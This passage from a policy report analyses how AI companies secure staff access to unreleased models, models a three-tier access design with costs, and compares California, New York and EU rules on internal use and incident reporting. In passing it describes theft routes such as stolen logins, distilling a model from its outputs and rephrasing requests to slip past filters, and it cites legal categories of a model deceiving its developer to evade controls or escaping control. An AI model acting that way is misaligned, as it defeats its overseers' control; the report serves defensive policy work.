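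Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is more definite that government is needed. It argues that level five requires powers only a government has, and that companies will underinvest because each extra layer costs them more while much of the benefit goes to others.

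In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND applies its framework to the techniques that make AI systems better. No limit on outgoing data can protect these secrets. RAND identifies 44 ways of stealing them, some of which need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A thief could also ask a staff model with access to the company's code to explain a technique.

MATS, an AI safety training programme, says in a researcher's profile that the level five task force is now building mock data centres in coordination with leading AI companies.

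### Which level do the companies meet?

*Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading AI companies broadly at level three. It credits Anthropic with one level-four measure, letting computers run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, but it does this through its network, while level four requires doing it through hardware. The essay finds less public detail about OpenAI, which describes its security in terms of general standards such as ISO 27001.

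RAND wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the measures in the lower levels of its newer framework. This guess covers only the techniques.

Staff access seems less secure than RAND's level three, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A group of enthusiasts used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks with a contractor's login, and three researchers got into OpenAI employees' accounts. Anthropic has also admitted that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment than it has made. But RAND's levels measure the security of model weights, and nobody in those cases is known to have reached any, so a company could plausibly meet level three for its weights even if its chat interface is well below that level.

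### Three endpoints for 3,000 people

A company can set different levels of protection for different staff. For example, an AI company with 3,000 employees and an unreleased model that is very good at hacking could offer the model in three ways.

All 3,000 employees can use a chat page. It refuses to help with hacking, shows only a summary of the model's reasoning and limits each person to 50,000 tokens of output a day.

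The 600 engineers can also use an API for their programs and coding agents. It has the same filters and a limit of 15 million output tokens a day, which is about what OpenAI's median researcher would use at the prices assumed in the section on distillation.

Forty researchers can use the model without filters and see its full reasoning and raw probabilities. They work on separate computers in a locked room with no internet connection, and a second person has to approve anything they take out.

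The next table compares this with a single endpoint that gives everybody everything. The last column uses the earlier assumption of a one-in-a-thousand chance per user per year:

| What the thief wants | People it could start from with one open endpoint | With three endpoints | Chance of a lost or lent login in a year, with three endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few ordinary answers to leak | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
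| 1,000 long training examples within a week | 3,000 | 600 | 45% |
| Unfiltered help with hacking | 3,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Full reasoning and raw probabilities | 3,000 | 40 | 4% |

The split does not prevent screenshots, but it makes copying much harder, because someone with one chat account would need 200 days to collect 1,000 long examples. An engineer's account could still produce them in 16 hours, so the API limit mainly prevents larger collections. At that rate, a collection the size of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would take 100 days, which gives the company time to notice.

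The risk from access to the unfiltered model falls the most. The true risk should be below 4%, since a stolen login is useless to anyone who can't get into the room. Theft of the weights is a separate problem. If the company follows RAND, 20 people can copy them under either arrangement.

These numbers hold only if the endpoints are separate, so that nobody can reach the research model by putting its name in an ordinary API request. Filters can also fail. A thief could target any of the 3,000 chat accounts, and with one of them might find a way to phrase a request that gets past the filters and has the model help with an attack.

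### What the split costs

Filters cause trouble for honest employees. If 3,000 people each ask 20 questions a day and the filters wrongly refuse 1% of them, that makes 600 mistaken refusals a day. Most people will rephrase the question and carry on. Security engineers will have a harder time, because much of their legitimate work looks like hacking. The company could give them temporary access to the research room, but it would have to remember to end that access.

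The API limit creates work for whoever reviews requests to raise it. Suppose each of the 600 engineers needs a higher limit once a month, and each request takes 15 minutes to review. Reviews would then take 150 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job. Engineers could lose more time waiting. If each is stuck for two hours per request, the company loses 1,200 hours a month, the work of seven or eight people. Automatically approving small increases within ten minutes would cut that loss to 100 hours, though a thief could also request a small increase.

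New versions would also reach staff later. If the company makes one every week and needs a day to test the filters on it, everyone outside the research room waits an extra day, which is a nuisance for an engineer who has been promised a fix.

Separate servers also waste some computing power, since the 40 researchers may leave theirs idle overnight. The company could save money by running all three endpoints on the same machines and having the gateway apply different rules to each. But a single flaw in the gateway might then give every employee the unfiltered model, so for this model I think the separate machines are worth paying for.

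The research room itself takes fairly little staff time. If it takes each of the 40 researchers half an hour a day, the company loses 20 hours a day, or the work of two and a half people out of 3,000. The room also reduces by almost 99% the number of people from whom a thief could get unfiltered access. A company that can make only one of these changes should probably start with the research room.

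## What the law requires for models used only internally

Companies still mostly decide for themselves how strictly to protect staff access to unreleased models. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover models before release, but these laws deal mainly with model weights and catastrophes. In California or New York, a company that discovers an outsider has been using its unreleased model for weeks might not have to report the incident to the government.

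### Who has to comply, and since when

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows the wording of California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York began registering developers in November and that Illinois's own law, SB 315, starts in 2027.

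The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those rules until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). Companies can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply, but following it isn't conclusive proof.

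| | California | New York | EU, for companies that sign the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Regular report on internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | None specifically. A general report on each model is due when it goes on the market |
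| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Both states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must file the regular reports. Smaller developers of covered models must also report incidents, but the main fines apply only to the large developers.

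### What the states require

*California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally" and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders. New York requires the same three things. A company could satisfy the rule on weights by describing its encryption in detail, without mentioning who may query the model.

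As Delaney and colleagues point out, neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. But a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A company that promises to restrict staff access therefore takes on a legal duty that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company with $500 million in sales.

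Both states also require a company to publish a report when it deploys a new model. They define deployment as making the model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company therefore doesn't have to publish this report for a model used only by staff and outside testers. Officials would have to learn about such a model from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk.

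Those summaries cover catastrophic risk, which is the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A thief who uses a stolen login to get help with a biological weapon could create such a risk, but one who directs the model through each step of a cyberattack arguably would not, because a human is overseeing it.

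### What the European Code adds

The Code is much more detailed on security. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to plan for hostile insiders and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million. Its measures include multi-factor login, limits on shared accounts, zero trust and a register of every place that holds a copy of the weights. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims.

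One group of measures covers "interface-access to unreleased model parameters" (parameters are also called weights). A company must authorise only the people and programs that need this access, and check the list of those authorised at least every six months. It must also review the software for leaks and use methods such as limits on output speed.

It isn't clear whether the measures cover Maya, the engineer in the earlier examples, when she uses a chat page. The server uses the weights to compute her answer, but she can't read them. On a narrow reading, the measures apply only to researchers whose programs can handle the weights directly. If they also apply to Maya, the company would have to justify her access twice a year. This broader reading would do more to protect unreleased models, although the stated aim of the speed limits is to stop theft of the weights.

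The Code defines "use" to include use by the developer itself, and companies may continue using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. But the Code's main report is due only when a model goes on the market, and Delaney and colleagues call the EU rules' application to internal use "less clear-cut" than that of the states' rules. If a company never puts a model on the market, the AI Office might learn of it only from the report on another model. That report must include the company's plans for developing the reported model further, including with the help of other AI models.

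### When is an incident reportable?

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

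None of these mentions access to a model's answers. Even if a foreign government copied all the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the incident to either state unless the theft led to physical harm or a catastrophe.

Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws went further. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some types of incident to those that actually result in harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that New York's original definition of an incident could have included unauthorised access to model weights if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final New York text "dials back" developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry.

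California kept a slightly wider definition in its whistleblower rules, where theft of weights also counts if it causes loss of property. This affects which employees are protected when they speak up, but not what the company must report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists whistleblower protection as a feature of California's law that New York's lacks.

The Code, by contrast, gives a company five days to report after learning that its model's involvement led to "a serious cybersecurity breach", including theft of the weights, even if nobody was hurt. But the Code doesn't define "serious", and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting incidents as an unanswered question.

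### Three events under these rules

Suppose that all three sets of rules are in force, the models are large enough to be covered, and nobody is hurt.

| Event | Report due in California or New York? | Report due under the Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaks a key to unreleased models | No | Probably not, unless an outsider uses it |
| An outsider queries a restricted model | No | Arguably yes, within five days |
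| An employee distils an unreleased model | No | Unclear, probably not |

**The leaked key.** A key like xAI's gives access to answers, so the states' rule on weights doesn't apply. Under the Code, an unused key looks more like a "near miss", meaning a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. A company doesn't have to report a near miss separately, though it may have to update its report on the model. If an outsider does use the key, the wording becomes awkward, because the Code asks whether the model's involvement led to the breach, and here the breach led to the model. However, the Code counts stolen weights as a breach, and in that case too the model may simply be what the thief took. (Both xAI leaks happened before any of these duties began.)

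An outsider who queries a model probably doesn't gain access to its weights under either state's law, because both states define a weight as a number inside the model and the outsider sees only text. A lawyer might argue otherwise, since the server uses the weights to answer. SB 53 was already in force when the Discord group used Claude Mythos Preview, but on the published facts Anthropic probably did not have to file an incident report with California. The case for reporting is stronger under the Code, which lists "unauthorised access" as a risk that security must address, separately from model theft. The Code's reporting rule doesn't repeat those words, but a cautious company would still report the event.

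An employee who distils a model has permission to use it and never touches the weights. The Code's definition of insider threats includes industrial spies, so a company has to defend against such an employee. But its definition of theft covers "weights or associated assets" that someone takes from secure storage. Answers that the model generates on request don't come from storage, although a saved collection of them might. An employee who calculated a model's last layer from its token scores would have obtained weights, but even this wouldn't be reportable in the two states without an injury.

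A state could still become involved indirectly. Any of the three events might show that the company had broken its own framework. An event might also change the company's assessment of the risk from internal use, and so appear in the company's next summary.

New York could also close part of the gap without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets its oversight office consider additional reporting requirements. The governor has already raised the possibility of requiring further safeguards, such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

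### A proposal for reports on internal use

The laws let companies decide most of what goes into an internal-use report. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a common format meant to satisfy all three sets of rules and go beyond the legal minimum. The format covers any internal model that poses more risk than the company's released ones, whether because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out.

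The company would argue that using the model internally doesn't add meaningfully to the risk from AI that is already public. It would make this argument separately for a misbehaving model and a malicious insider, considering the means, motive and opportunity of each. An insider's means include the help the model gives with weapons or hacking beyond what public models give. Background checks and security violations provide evidence about motive, and opportunity depends on the insider's access.

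The section on access would include the head counts mentioned earlier and explain who qualifies for each kind of access. It would also say whether the company logs every interaction, looks for unusual use, limits the rate of requests and requires several people to approve sensitive operations. The company with three endpoints in the previous section might report that 40 people have access to the unfiltered model. If its next report gave 400, a regulator would know to ask about the increase.

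A new report would be due within 14 days if a model or an incident undermined the previous safety argument, and every three months otherwise. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to staff on 24 February 2026, so under the 14-day deadline a report would have been due by about 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. If reports were only quarterly, officials might have waited until late May.

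Delaney and colleagues would also require a new safety argument after any significant, unforeseen security incident, even if nobody was hurt and the weights were safe. The outsider's use of a restricted model would probably qualify, and so might the employee's distillation if the company discovered it. The proposal's weak point is that it covers outside hackers only when they work with an insider, so a company could follow it closely and still say little about stolen logins. The proposal could easily also require companies to report the number of suspected thefts and how long they took to cancel each login.

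### Would the reports help attackers?

To avoid this, Delaney and colleagues would put the material on insiders in a separate, confidential annex. Both states already restrict which officials can read internal-use reports, and both exempt them from public records requests. (New York's exemption seems to cite the wrong section for the summaries, which a court would probably treat as a slip.)

Even confidential reports can be stolen, and every regulator that holds a copy is another place to steal them from. New York may pass summaries to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share safety reports between states. A secure platform is better than email, but it would put many companies' reports in one place. It is probably safest for companies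 to report totals and test results, and leave out names, server addresses and unfixed weaknesses.

### Would they cost too much?

AI companies change their internal models constantly, and writing a full report on every version would take security staff away from security work. Under the proposal, a company would report only on its riskiest model, could reuse recent test results, and could largely repeat its last report if little had changed. Minor changes, such as adding one tool, wouldn't require a new report by themselves.

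A company that sends all requests through a gateway should be able to produce the access figures easily by counting permissions. A company without a gateway might need weeks to work out who can use its unreleased model, but it needs to know that anyway.

Regulators may have difficulty finding people who can judge the reports. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting is only as useful as the regulator's ability to assess it, and New York's oversight office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026. The office will need people who understand the security of frontier models, and the companies it regulates want to hire them too. Money may be less of an obstacle, since the RAISE Act charges the office's costs to the large developers it oversees.
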